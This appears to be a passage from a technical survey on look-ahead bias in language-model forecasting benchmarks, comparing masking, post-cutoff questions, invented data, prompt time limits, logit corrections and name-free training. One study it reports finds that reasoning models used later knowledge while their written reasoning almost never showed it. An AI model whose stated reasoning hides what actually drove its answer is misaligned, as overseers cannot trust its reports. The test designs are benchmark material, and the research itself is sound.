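In a matching test, the model receives both the text and the data, so the tester should check what each reveals alone and then what they reveal together. A vague headline and an ordinary price series might each fit many companies, but only one company may fit both.

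### Could a model recognise a masked game?

Ten masked plays from a basketball game contain few of the details that make company news recognisable. Many players make three-point shots from 25 feet, and play-by-play records use much the same wording from game to game. One exception is a record-breaking field goal in football, whose length alone might identify the game.

The sequence of plays may still be unique. GAMETime's 3,276 basketball games contain about 1.5 million stretches of ten consecutive events. If each event could take ten equally likely forms, depending on the type of play, the team and the distance, there would be 10¹⁰ possible sequences, and the chance that another stretch matched a given one would be about 0.015%. Even with four forms per event, there would be about a million possible sequences, so a given stretch would probably match only one or two others.

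A program or agent with access to the full records could therefore find most of the games by searching for the sequence. A language model without such access would need to have memorised the plays, which it could not have done for the games GAMETime uses because they took place after the model's training cutoff. It might still guess a team from its style of play, such as taking unusually many three-point shots, but ten events give little evidence of style.

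Recognising the plays would also not be enough to answer a standard GAMETime question. The model would have to link the win probabilities to the same game without team names or a date in the prompt. It might do this if it had memorised how the game went. For example, if Team A was far behind at that point, it could look for a series with low values.

The risk is greater in GAMETime's Bitcoin questions, where the headlines can still contain names and the prices are real. A model that recognises a famous event in a headline could choose that headline because the price level fits the event's date, without checking whether the price rose or fell.

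A tester could adapt the method of Dehkordi and colleagues to check whether a model recognises sports games from masked text. Each question would show the model ten masked plays and ask which of four games, listed with their teams and dates, they came from. All four games should come from the same part of the season and involve teams that appear about equally often in the test, so that the model can't score well by picking the best-known teams. Guessing would score 25% on average, so with 400 questions, a score above about 29% would be evidence of recognition.

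The tester should run this test once with games from before the model's training cutoff and once with later ones. If the model scored above chance only on the earlier games, that would suggest it remembered them. If it scored above chance on both sets, it could be recognising teams by their style, or the masked text might still contain a clue such as a team code. A further run with only the win probabilities would show whether the model could recognise the game from those numbers.

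## When masking lowers a score, was it leakage or lost information?

A model's score can fall after masking because the mask closed a shortcut, or because it removed something that a careful reader would have used. Names can also mislead a model, and then hiding them raises its score. If these effects simply add up, the gap between the two scores is:

unmasked score − masked score = L + I − D

Masking can lower a model's score by removing leakage or useful information, and can raise it by removing names that had misled the model. A fall of 10 points could be all leakage or all lost information. It could also be 12 points from leakage and 4 from lost information, less 6 regained because the misleading names are gone. The masked and unmasked scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

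### Names that mislead

Glasserman and Lin (2023) found early evidence that names can mislead a language model. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, they asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. They then replaced the company's name and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. To compare the answers, they simulated a strategy that bought shares on good news and bet against them on bad news, holding each position for about a day.

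The model's training data ended in September 2021. The table shows average daily returns before and after that date, for headlines collected from the web and for headlines from the news agency Thomson Reuters. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if hiding the names had no effect.

| Headlines | Period | With names | Names hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | January 2015 to September 2021 | 0.251% | 0.310% | 0.066 |
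| Thomson Reuters | January 2015 to September 2021 | 0.107% | 0.138% | 0.017 |
| Web | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.163% | 0.111% | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.061% | 0.122% | 0.064 |

The results for the training period are surprising, because remembering what a share did next should help a trader. If hiding the names improved returns anyway, the names must have hurt returns in some other way, by more than the memories helped. Glasserman and Lin use "distraction effect" for everything a name does to the model's answer apart from triggering a memory of what happened next, so the term includes helpful background knowledge as well as misleading associations.

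In one example, a headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan, another drug company, for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 rated this as bad news for Allergan when the name was visible and good news when it was masked. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but fell 15% six months later when the deal collapsed. GPT-3.5 may have learned about the collapse in training, but that would not help it predict the next day's price.

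Only one of the four differences is significant at the 5% level. After the training period, the web headlines did better with names left in, though that could be chance. The evidence for distraction is stronger for the Thomson Reuters headlines, which cover larger companies that the model probably knew more about.

Glasserman and Lin suggest that names made the model overconfident. For web headlines in the training period, trades lost 2.42% on average when the model misjudged the named version but stayed neutral on the masked one, and 0.97% when it misjudged the masked version but stayed neutral on the named one. But the second case was about 12 times as common, so the larger average loss from misjudging named headlines does not alone explain why masking did better.

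### A masked score as a weaker copy

A model can't remember the outcomes of events that happened after its training cutoff, so if masking weakens its forecasts of those events, lost recall isn't the cause. Wu and colleagues used this to separate the effect of recall from that of lost information.

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 2,488 earnings calls from the 14 months after its October 2023 cutoff. For each call, the model estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company within 12 months. A downgrade means the agency has become less confident that the company will repay its debts. The model made one estimate from the original call and one from each of two masked versions, one produced with standard entity recognition and the other with entity neutering.

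They describe a masked estimate as a weaker copy of the original estimate, plus an error that varies from one document to the next:

A = ρR + u

R is the score from the raw text and A is the score from the masked text, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ, is about 0.90 in this test. The error u is the part of A that is unrelated to R, and its variance is 1 − ρ², or about 0.19.

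Now suppose that the raw score captures everything useful in both versions. The outcome Y is then:

Y = μ + βR + ε

Here μ is a constant, β measures how strongly the raw score predicts the outcome, and ε is the part of the outcome that neither score could predict. If the masked score is the only score in the regression, its coefficient should be smaller, ρβ, because the error u adds variation that doesn't help predict the outcome. If the regression includes both scores, the masked one should add nothing, because it contains nothing beyond R except u.

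If the model had learned the outcomes, its score would instead predict them better before the cutoff than after it. Before the cutoff, the score would be R + γε, where γ is the share of the unpredictable part, ε, that the model remembers.

### Forecasting credit downgrades

The results fit the lost-information explanation. In the table, a coefficient of 0.061 means the chance of a downgrade was 6.1 percentage points higher when the model's score was one standard deviation higher. All the regressions control for the company's finances, industry and the quarter.

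| | Raw text | Entity recognition | Entity neutering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient when used alone | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| Coefficient of the masked score beside the raw score | – | −0.012 | −0.007 |
| Coefficient of the raw score beside the masked score | – | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Extra predictive power before the cutoff | −0.005 | −0.009 | −0.010 |

Masking removed about a fifth to a quarter of the score's predictive power. When the raw score was also in the regression, it remained a strong predictor, and neither masked score added detectable predictive power.

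For the last row, Wu and colleagues added calls from November 2022 to October 2023 and kept only companies that appeared in both periods. None of the scores predicted downgrades significantly better before the cutoff than after it. Some of those forecasts ran well past October 2023, so the model could not have memorized all the outcomes. The researchers therefore repeated the test with downgrades within three months and again found no sign of memorization.

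Memory may still have played a part. For the raw text, the 95% interval around the 12-month result runs from about −0.037 to +0.027. At the upper end, the score would be almost 50% more powerful before the cutoff.

Before the cutoff, the coefficients work out at 0.056 for the raw text and 0.038 after entity recognition, a gap of 0.018. After the cutoff, when there were no remembered outcomes to remove, the gap was still 0.014. If masking loses the same amount of information in both periods, recall accounts for only the remaining 0.004, which is small compared with the uncertainty. A researcher with only the pre-cutoff calls could be misled into concluding that masking had removed look-ahead bias.

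### What the mask took away

To find out which details mattered, Wu and colleagues repeated the entity-recognition test four times, each time leaving one kind of detail visible.

| Details left visible | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.061 |
| Numbers, including dates and amounts of money | 0.058 |
| Agents, mainly companies and people | 0.058 |
| Other names, such as products and laws | 0.051 |
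| Places | 0.049 |
| Nothing | 0.047 |

Restoring only the numbers recovered 0.011 of the 0.014 lost to masking, and restoring only the agents recovered the same amount. Together these exceed the total loss, so numbers and agents must partly substitute for each other. Both are also much more common in the calls than places or other names, which may partly explain why they matter more. The standard error of each coefficient is about 0.01, so the exact order of importance is uncertain.

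Wu and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. An announcement of 10,000 redundancies may be a sign of deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but of careful cost control at a very profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

The researchers next checked whether masking led the model to rely on different evidence or to interpret the same passage differently. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each call on ten factors that S&P uses, such as liquidity and competitive position, and to support each rating with an exact quotation. For competitive position, only 34% of the quotations from the raw calls still matched after entity recognition. Even when the model gave evidence for a factor in both versions, its rating of the masked one was usually more pessimistic.

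The researchers divided the loss between the two kinds of change by computing one score with only the evidence changed and another with only the interpretation changed. How much each change lowers the score depends on which comes first, so they averaged the two orders. Under both masking methods, changed evidence accounted for about 41% of the loss, and different interpretations of the same evidence accounted for about 59%.

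These percentages divide up a very small drop. With entity recognition, the regression explained 21.8% of the variation in downgrades, down from 22.6%. The split also depends on a program that checks whether two quotations come from the same passage. Neutering can paraphrase a passage so heavily that the program misses the match and counts the paraphrase as new evidence.

### Finding the documents that masking damaged most

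An average loss may hide large differences between documents. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate an "anonymization gap" for each one:

g = |A/ρ − R|

Dividing A by ρ undoes the average shrinkage. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a call has a raw score of 1. If its masked score is 0.9, then A/ρ is 1 and the gap is 0. If its masked score is 1.8, then A/ρ is 2 and the gap is 1.

Among documents with a gap of g, the masked score's coefficient should be:

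b(g) = β/[ρ(1 + g²)]

The formula follows from writing the masked score as A = ρ(R + v), where v is the rescaled error u/ρ, equal to either +g or −g. The useful part, R, has a variance of 1 and the error adds g², so the score's variance is ρ²(1 + g²). Its covariance with the outcome stays at ρβ, and dividing this by the variance gives b(g).

With β = 0.061 and ρ = 0.9, the coefficient is 0.068 at g = 0 and half that, 0.034, at g = 1. The coefficient at g = 0 is higher than β because the masked scores there are exactly the raw scores scaled down, so each unit of the masked score corresponds to more than one unit of the raw score. A gap of 1 is unusual here, since the standard deviation of v is about 0.48. At g = 0.48 the formula gives 0.055, which equals ρβ.

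As predicted, the masked score's coefficient was smaller when the gap was larger. For a gap one standard deviation larger, it was about 37% smaller with entity recognition and 24% smaller with neutering. A tester can calculate the gap without knowing any outcomes, so it is useful for finding documents to check by hand. But the gap measures only how much the raw and masked scores disagree, and masking could produce a large gap by removing a remembered outcome from an old document's raw score.

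### What the argument assumes

The argument needs the right cutoff date and three further assumptions:

1. **The raw score contains everything useful in the masked score.** This would be false if names misled the model, because the masked score would then be better in some respects.
2. **The relationship between scores and outcomes is otherwise the same before and after the cutoff.** If forecasting became easier for some other reason, the change could look like memory or hide it.
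3. **The document-specific error is symmetric and independent of the raw score.** Only the gap formula needs this.

The first two seem reasonable for downgrades but not for share prices. When Wu and colleagues used the tone of earnings calls to predict share returns, the masked score kept a coefficient of 0.775 alongside the raw score's 1.822, so it still added predictive information. The scores were also significantly less predictive before the cutoff, which neither memory nor its absence would explain. The researchers conclude that their cutoff test is uninformative for returns.

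The cost of masking also varied widely between tasks and models. All the results below are from after the cutoff and use entity recognition.

| Forecast | Model | Raw coefficient | Masked coefficient | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade, from earnings calls | o3-mini | 0.070 | 0.046 | 34% |
| Downgrade, from earnings calls | GPT-4o-mini | 0.061 | 0.047 | 23% |
| Downgrade, from earnings calls | GPT-4o | 0.058 | 0.049 | 16% |
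| Share return, from earnings calls | GPT-4o-mini | 2.487 | 2.331 | 6% |
| Share return, from headlines | GPT-4o-mini | 0.439 | 0.432 | 2% |

A tester therefore can't take the loss from one task and subtract it from the gap in another.

### Is the gap an upper limit on look-ahead bias?

Engelberg and colleagues, who developed entity neutering, describe the difference between raw and neutered results as "an upper bound on look-ahead bias" in an abstract on a University of Chile seminar page. Wu and colleagues object that the difference can also reflect lost information, since it persists after the model's training cutoff.

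This objection makes the limit less useful, but not wrong. If names never mislead the model and masking removes all the look-ahead bias, the gap equals L + I, which is at least L. In the downgrade test after the cutoff, the gap was 0.014 and the look-ahead bias should have been zero. The limit held, but as an estimate of the bias it would have been too high by the full 0.014.

Misleading names are a more serious problem for the claim. If L is 8 points, I is 2 and D is 6, the gap is only 4 points, half the true leakage. Glasserman and Lin's results for the training period are an extreme case, with masked headlines doing better and the gap turning negative. The limit can also fail if the model still recognises the masked text, because any recall that survives masking inflates both scores, so the gap doesn't include it.

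### Looking for recall directly

Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring recall separately, with their question about whether a company's shares rose or fell on a given day. They add the probabilities of "up" and "down" to get a number K between 0 and 1, which shows how ready the model is to commit itself instead of answering "unknown". They then let the effect of the model's news forecast vary with K:

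price change = φF + ηK + δ(F × K) + other terms

F is the forecast, scored as −1 for bad news, 0 for neutral and 1 for good. A forecast one point higher goes with a price change that is φ higher when K is 0 and φ + δ higher when K is 1, so a positive δ is a sign of recall.

For share prices, φ was 0.141 percentage points and δ was 0.162, so the forecast's effect was more than twice as large where the model's confidence in its recall of the outcome was 100%. A second test, which used earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending on things such as buildings and equipment, gave a weaker result in the same direction. The forecast's effect was about 12% stronger when K was one standard deviation higher.

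In 2024, after the cutoff, K was below 0.0001 for every company and date in the share-price test, which is good evidence that K measures something learned in training. The forecasts still worked without recall, and their coefficient was higher in 2024 (0.436) than before the cutoff (0.21), so recall cannot be the only source of their accuracy. The rise also shows that comparing accuracy before and after a cutoff can be misleading if something else changed too.

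A positive δ indicates that recall affected the forecasts, but it doesn't measure how much of their accuracy came from recall. Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, raised further objections to an earlier version of the paper. The model may answer most readily about famous companies and turbulent periods, for which news might be easier to interpret even without recall. It may also recall an outcome when asked directly but not use it in a forecast, or recall it only when prompted by a headline.

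The test can also miss perfect memory, because perfect memory and no memory give the same coefficient. Suppose the forecast is the predictable part of the outcome plus a share c of the surprise, and the predictable part and the surprise have the same variance. The coefficient of the forecast is then (1 + c)/(1 + c²), which is 1 with no memory (c = 0), 1.2 when c is 0.5, and 1 again with perfect memory (c = 1). The proof in the June 2026 version of the paper covers only incomplete leakage.

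Jingyu He suggests combining the recall question with masking. The tester subtracts the masked forecast from the unmasked one and checks whether the difference is in the direction the model recalls. As a control, the tester repeats the recall question with the wrong date or company. The recalled direction should then be unrelated to the difference.

This would come closer to separating recall from lost information, but accurate memories and useful information both move forecasts towards the truth. Cases where the model misremembers the outcome might be the most revealing. If restoring the name moved the forecast towards the false memory, better information would be an unlikely explanation.

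### Separating the causes in GAMETime's number test

When Tan and colleagues replaced the numbers in news reports with symbols, GPT-4o's scores fell by 19 to 45 points, depending on the subject. Repeating the test with events from after the model's training cutoff would not show how much of the fall was leakage, because a model can match a price in a headline to the same price in the series without having seen the event in training.

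In a matching test, masking can lower scores after the cutoff by removing a shortcut, such as a price that appears in both the text and the data. Names were also a shortcut in the sports questions, where they raised scores on games from after the cutoff. By the reasoning Wu and colleagues use for downgrades, any such fall would count as lost information. That makes sense in their task, because anything in an earnings call that helps predict a downgrade is legitimate evidence.

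Rescaling could separate leakage from lost information. The design below is an inference from how the leakage channels work, and Tan and colleagues did not test it. It uses four versions of each question, shown here with a shortened form of the invented Bitcoin headline. The tester removes dates from every version so they do not affect the comparison.

| Version | Closing prices in the series | Headline | What the change blocks |
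|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $44,900, $41,300 | Bitcoin drops 8% to $41,300 | Nothing |
| Text and series rescaled together | $31,430, $28,910 | Bitcoin drops 8% to $28,910 | Recall from the price level |
| Text rescaled alone | $44,900, $41,300 | Bitcoin drops 8% to $53,690 | Direct matching of prices |
| Numbers replaced with symbols | $44,900, $41,300 | Bitcoin drops α to α | Direct matching, and use of the 8% |

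Rescaling the text and series together keeps the price in the text matched to the series, so a fall in the score would suggest that the model had been recognising real prices. Rescaling the text alone breaks that match but keeps the percentage, which the model can still check against the series. The difference in score between this version and the one with symbols estimates how much useful information the symbols remove.

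In an invented example, a model scores 84% on the original version, 82% with both text and data rescaled, 60% with only the text rescaled and 45% with symbols. Of the 39-point fall, recognising price levels would account for about 2 points, direct matching for most of the 24 points lost when only the text was rescaled, and missing information for the last 15.

If the tester rescales only the text and multiplies every price in an option by 1.3, a capable model could notice the constant ratio and match the prices anyway. The tester should therefore use a different multiplier for each headline, but the same one for all the dollar amounts within it, which preserves the percentage change between them. The new prices should come from the same range in all four options. Otherwise, the right option might still stand out because its prices are closest to the series.

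A model might also reject the right headline because $53,690 contradicts the series. To prevent this, every version of the prompt could include a note that prices in the headlines may use different units from the series. Without that note, the score might fall only because the false prices misled the model.

If the series itself consists of percentages, as it might for influenza, the tester would also have to rescale percentages in the text. For example, a report that 4.2% of doctor's visits were for flu-like illness could match a value of 4.2 directly.

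Each model should answer the same questions in all four versions, which makes the comparisons more precise. If a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong from one version to another, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points with 100 questions and 2 points with 400. The 100 questions that Tan and colleagues used for each subject would probably be enough to detect a large matching effect, but not a recall effect of 2 points.

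After rescaling, a model could still recognise a famous event from the words of a headline and remember that Bitcoin fell that week. This recall could raise the score in all four versions and largely cancel out when the tester compares them. To help detect it, the tester could use a recall question like the one Gao and colleagues used, asking the model whether Bitcoin rose or fell over those dates without showing it any headlines or prices.

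## When do new data, invented data or changes to the model work better than masking?

New data, invented data and changes to the model prevent recall better than masking does, but they do little to stop a model from matching names, dates or numbers that appear in both the text and the data, because this doesn't require memory.

### How long do new questions last?

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) generates new questions automatically. Its program searches Wikidata, a public database of dated facts, for facts that changed after a model's cutoff. For example, the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023. The program finds a version of Messi's Wikipedia page from after the move, checks that its summary mentions both Messi and the new club, and asks which team he plays for. Human checkers found that about 97% of the answers were right.

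The multiple-choice version offers the new club, the old club, "unknown" and a random answer from another question. The old club is a good distractor, because a model that relies on outdated memory will choose it. The random answer can be a poor distractor, as in the printed example, where it is "Prime Minister of Romania" rather than a football club.

The researchers call their questions strictly contamination-free, but news of a change can come out before its official date. If a club announces a signing in June and the contract starts in July, a model with a training cutoff between the two may have seen the answer in its training data. A model can also still match names when the facts are new, because Messi's name appears in both the question and the passage.

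Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, collected answers before the facts were public. Four AI agents with web search estimated 16 US economic statistics every hour until each official release. Over six months, the best agent, GPT-5, tied with a survey of professional economists on the main score. When the researchers kept the agents running for five days after a release, the estimates jumped to the published figure.

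A matching test can't use this design, because events must happen before anyone can write accounts of them. The nearest equivalent is to test a model within days of a game, with web search turned off.

A new question stays safe for an existing model unless someone retrains it. But newer models tend to have later cutoffs, which leaves fewer safe questions, and a comparison between models can use only events after their latest cutoff. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason for masking their share-trading test. Of their ten short test periods, only the last came after their main model's cutoff.

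*OracleProto* gives each question a last day of allowed information, which falls before the date of the answer. A model may answer the question only if its cutoff is no later than that day, so questions that are too old for new models can still be used to test older ones. The 300 questions have answers dated from 12 March to 21 September 2026. The latest cutoff recorded for any of the 15 models is 10 March, so all of them were eligible for every question.

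How quickly a tester can replace old questions depends on the series. The table shows how long it takes to collect 100 separate stretches of ten values for the series in GAMETime.

| Series | New values | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball win probability | About 460 a game | 3 games |
| Bitcoin price | 1 a day | 2.7 years |
| Petrol price or influenza | 1 a week | 19 years |
| US trade | 1 a month | 83 years |

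A tester could collect 100 basketball questions in about two weeks of the regular season, even with only one question from each game. New data on petrol, influenza and trade accumulate too slowly to supply a test of this size before newer models make it obsolete.

Web search can undo the benefit of fresh questions. In one *OracleProto* comparison, four models answered the 300 questions with search results restricted by date. Their scores were 12.7 to 16.4 points higher without a second filter to remove later information from those results. This difference is larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. The second filter also removed some legitimate material, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

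### Invented games and redrawn names

A model cannot recall a game that never took place. In an invented game of nine points, each team might have an even chance of winning each point. If Team A leads 4–3, it loses only if Team B wins both remaining points, so Team A's win probability is exactly 75%. If Team B wins the next point, that probability falls to 50%. A program can generate any number of these games, and their probabilities have none of the estimation error in ESPN's.

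This game is unrealistic because nothing happens in it except points. A solver doesn't need to know about rebounds or fouls, or to decide whether a small movement is noise. A high score would show that a model can apply one simple rule, which is weak evidence that it can interpret a real game.

More realistic invented data can reveal the answer in other ways. When Merrill and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories, series and questions, models answered most of the questions without seeing the series. Invented names can also appear in both the text and the data, so a model could still look for the option that mentions the Gulls and the Foxes, even though neither exists.

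A tester can also keep the real events and change the names, so that Marsh becomes Ellis in one version of a question and Ward in the next. Comparing scores across versions shows how much they depend on the choice of names. But if a new name appears in both the question and the correct option, a model can still pick that option by matching the name.

Redrawn names can be more useful when the tester chooses them to mislead the model. For example, a football question could name the two real teams but give their players' names to a distractor and other players' names to the right option. Real names determined GPT-4o's answers to an estimated 59% of football questions, and it scored 29% without them. If misleading names determined its answers equally often, it would score (1 − 0.59) × 29%, or about 12%. Tan and colleagues did not run this version. A score that far below chance would be stronger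 evidence of name matching than a gain from real names, which could have other causes.

### Do time limits in the prompt work?

Telling a model to ignore later events is easy, and if it worked, old data would be usable again. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on four tasks. They told models to assume an earlier date, with or without an explicit instruction to use no later information, and measured how often the answers contained later information anyway. For share prices and events, they counted only cases where the model answered correctly when asked directly.

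| Task | GPT-4o, date only | GPT-4o, with instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro, date only | Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price a year ahead | 86.6% | 7.2% | 36.2% | 5.9% |
| Give the date of an event a week ahead | 67.3% | 38.0% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Give the date of an event a year ahead | 12.1% | 3.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| List facts about a topic | 12.5% | 10.2% | 13.8% | 14.0% |
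| List notable research papers | 82.0% | 86.1% | 78.4% | 77.3% |

The instruction worked best on share prices, but GPT-4o's improvement there is misleading. The researchers counted a prediction as leaked if it was within 3% of the real price, so a model could pass by giving an absurd number. With the instruction, GPT-4o's predictions were on average $491 away from human analysts' forecasts, compared with $72 without it. The event questions are also flawed because they reveal what is going to happen. One asks a model to assume it is January 2012 and give the exact date on which the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground, and only a refusal counts as correct.

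Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, avoided both problems by scoring forecasts. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, about 200 yes-or-no questions settled before every model's cutoff and about 275 settled after every model's cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

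On average, the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in the models' performance between the two sets, with 91% for business questions and 33% for politics. The remaining gap was larger for reasoning models (0.086) than for the others (0.064). The reasoning models' written working contained no visible reference to later events 98.8% of the time, so a tester could rarely have found the leak by reading it.

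To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose knowledge extended to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a September cutoff, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have known the answers to, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. This points to leakage, though the comparison covers only two models. *OracleProto* cites the study to argue that a prompt cannot replace a real limit on what a model knows.

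### Correcting the model's output

Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust the logits with two small models. They train one on text that the large model should forget and the other on text that it may keep. The corrected score is:

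corrected = large + α(keep − forget)

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the odds of "rose" over "fell" are 9 to 1 in the large model, 4 to 1 in the "forget" model and even in the "keep" model. With α = 1, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/4, or 2.25 to 1, so the probability of "rose" falls from 90% to 69%.

Merchant and Levy applied this to Gemma 3 27B, which had memorised many company takeovers. The correction significantly reduced its recall of the chosen takeovers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. Running two 4-billion-parameter helper models adds about 30% to the computation per token. The method can fail if the small models use a different answer format from the large one, because the difference in scores then reflects format as well as memorisation.

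FinCAD, which Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed for share trading, needs no helper models. It runs the same model twice, once with the financial data and once without the data but with a prompt designed to bring out memories:

corrected = (1 + α) × with data − α × memory prompt

FinCAD sets α separately for each company and date. The correction is strong when the model is unusually confident about how a share performed after that date. If the model is equally confident about the company on every date, FinCAD attributes this to the company's reputation and does not correct for it.

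A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the memory prompt matters. Suppose the score with data is m + e, where m comes from memory and e from the data. If the memory prompt also produces m, the corrected score is m + (1 + α)e, so the correction amplifies the data's contribution but leaves memory's unchanged. When α = 1, the memory prompt would have to produce 2m to cancel the memory.

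Li, Wang and Ma had 11 models trade an S&P 500 index fund in 2010–2020, which the models' training data covered, and in 2025, which it did not. They ranked the models by return relative to risk in each period. If the earlier test measured skill, its ranking should resemble the one from 2025. The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings, averaged over every possible group of seven models.

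| Treatment of the 2010–2020 test | Correlation with the 2025 ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |
| Names masked | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge | 0.482 |

FinCAD's advantage disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out. The masking result is a poor guide to masking in general, because the mask replaced tickers and company names but left the dates, which could have revealed the market conditions. Masking may also have lowered the correlation by changing the task, since the 2025 ranking came from unmasked runs.

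FinCAD's correction can damage a model's other abilities. Applied at a fixed strength, it lowered DeepSeek-7B's score on school word problems by 21.3 points, but the other four models' average scores across five general benchmarks changed little.

Both methods need the model's logits, which a closed commercial model may not provide. GAMETime is an easier case than most because the answer is one letter, so the tester would need scores for only four tokens. But a reasoning model could use memorized information in its written reasoning before it gives the letter, and correcting only the last step would not remove the effect of that information.

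### Training a model without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text in which a program had replaced names with labels such as "PERSON184". They kept numbers and dates, and the program missed 10% to 13% of the names. They also trained identical models on the original text for comparison.

Without supporting text, the largest ordinary model answered 40.3% of factual questions correctly, and its counterpart trained on labels answered 3.8%. With the relevant text supplied, the counterpart did slightly better, at 49.8% against 46.8%. The first result may exaggerate how little the counterpart remembers, because the researchers' procedure also masks the questions, and no model could know from memory where "PERSON184" was born. The second result is more useful because it suggests that a model can learn to read without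 learning many facts about named people and places.

These models have at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned each one on every benchmark. A tester cannot retrain a closed commercial model in this way. A good score from a specially trained model also would not show that the commercial one reasons well.

### Which combinations cover which channels?

The table compares each method used alone. None of them removes cues in the options, so testers need to check for those separately by running the test without the series.

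| Method | Stops recall? | Stops reputation? | Stops matching? | Main cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names and numbers | Partly | Mostly | Yes, if complete | Lost information | Until models recognise the text |
| Events after the cutoff | Yes | No | No | Waiting for events | Until a model with a later cutoff |
| Invented events and names | Yes | Yes | No | Lost realism | As long as the tester writes new ones |
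| Real events with redrawn names | Partly | Mostly | No | Checking the new names | Until models recognise the events |
| Time limit in the prompt | Partly | No | No | Almost none | Needs retesting on each model |
| Corrected logits | Partly | Depends on the method | No | Access to logits | Needs setting up for each model |
| Training on anonymised text | Mostly | Mostly | No | Training a new model | As long as that model is in use |

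For sport, using new games and replacing names with role labels, as GAMETime does, prevents models from relying on recall or name matching, and mostly on reputation too. Invented games would add little because real ones are plentiful.

For daily prices, a tester can use events from after the model's release and replace the prices and dates in the text with symbols. If there are too few of these events, the tester can add older ones, rescale their price series, and ask a separate question about each to check whether the model remembers it. The tester should report scores for the two groups separately, since a much higher score on the older events could be a sign of recall.

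For monthly statistics, old data is the only practical source of real questions. Masking the text and rescaling the series would stop the model from simply matching names, dates and numbers, but it might still recall some of the data. If the model's logits are available, the tester could add a correction like Merchant and Levy's and see whether the score falls. With a closed model, the tester could use invented series to find out at least whether the model can do the reasoning without relying on memory.
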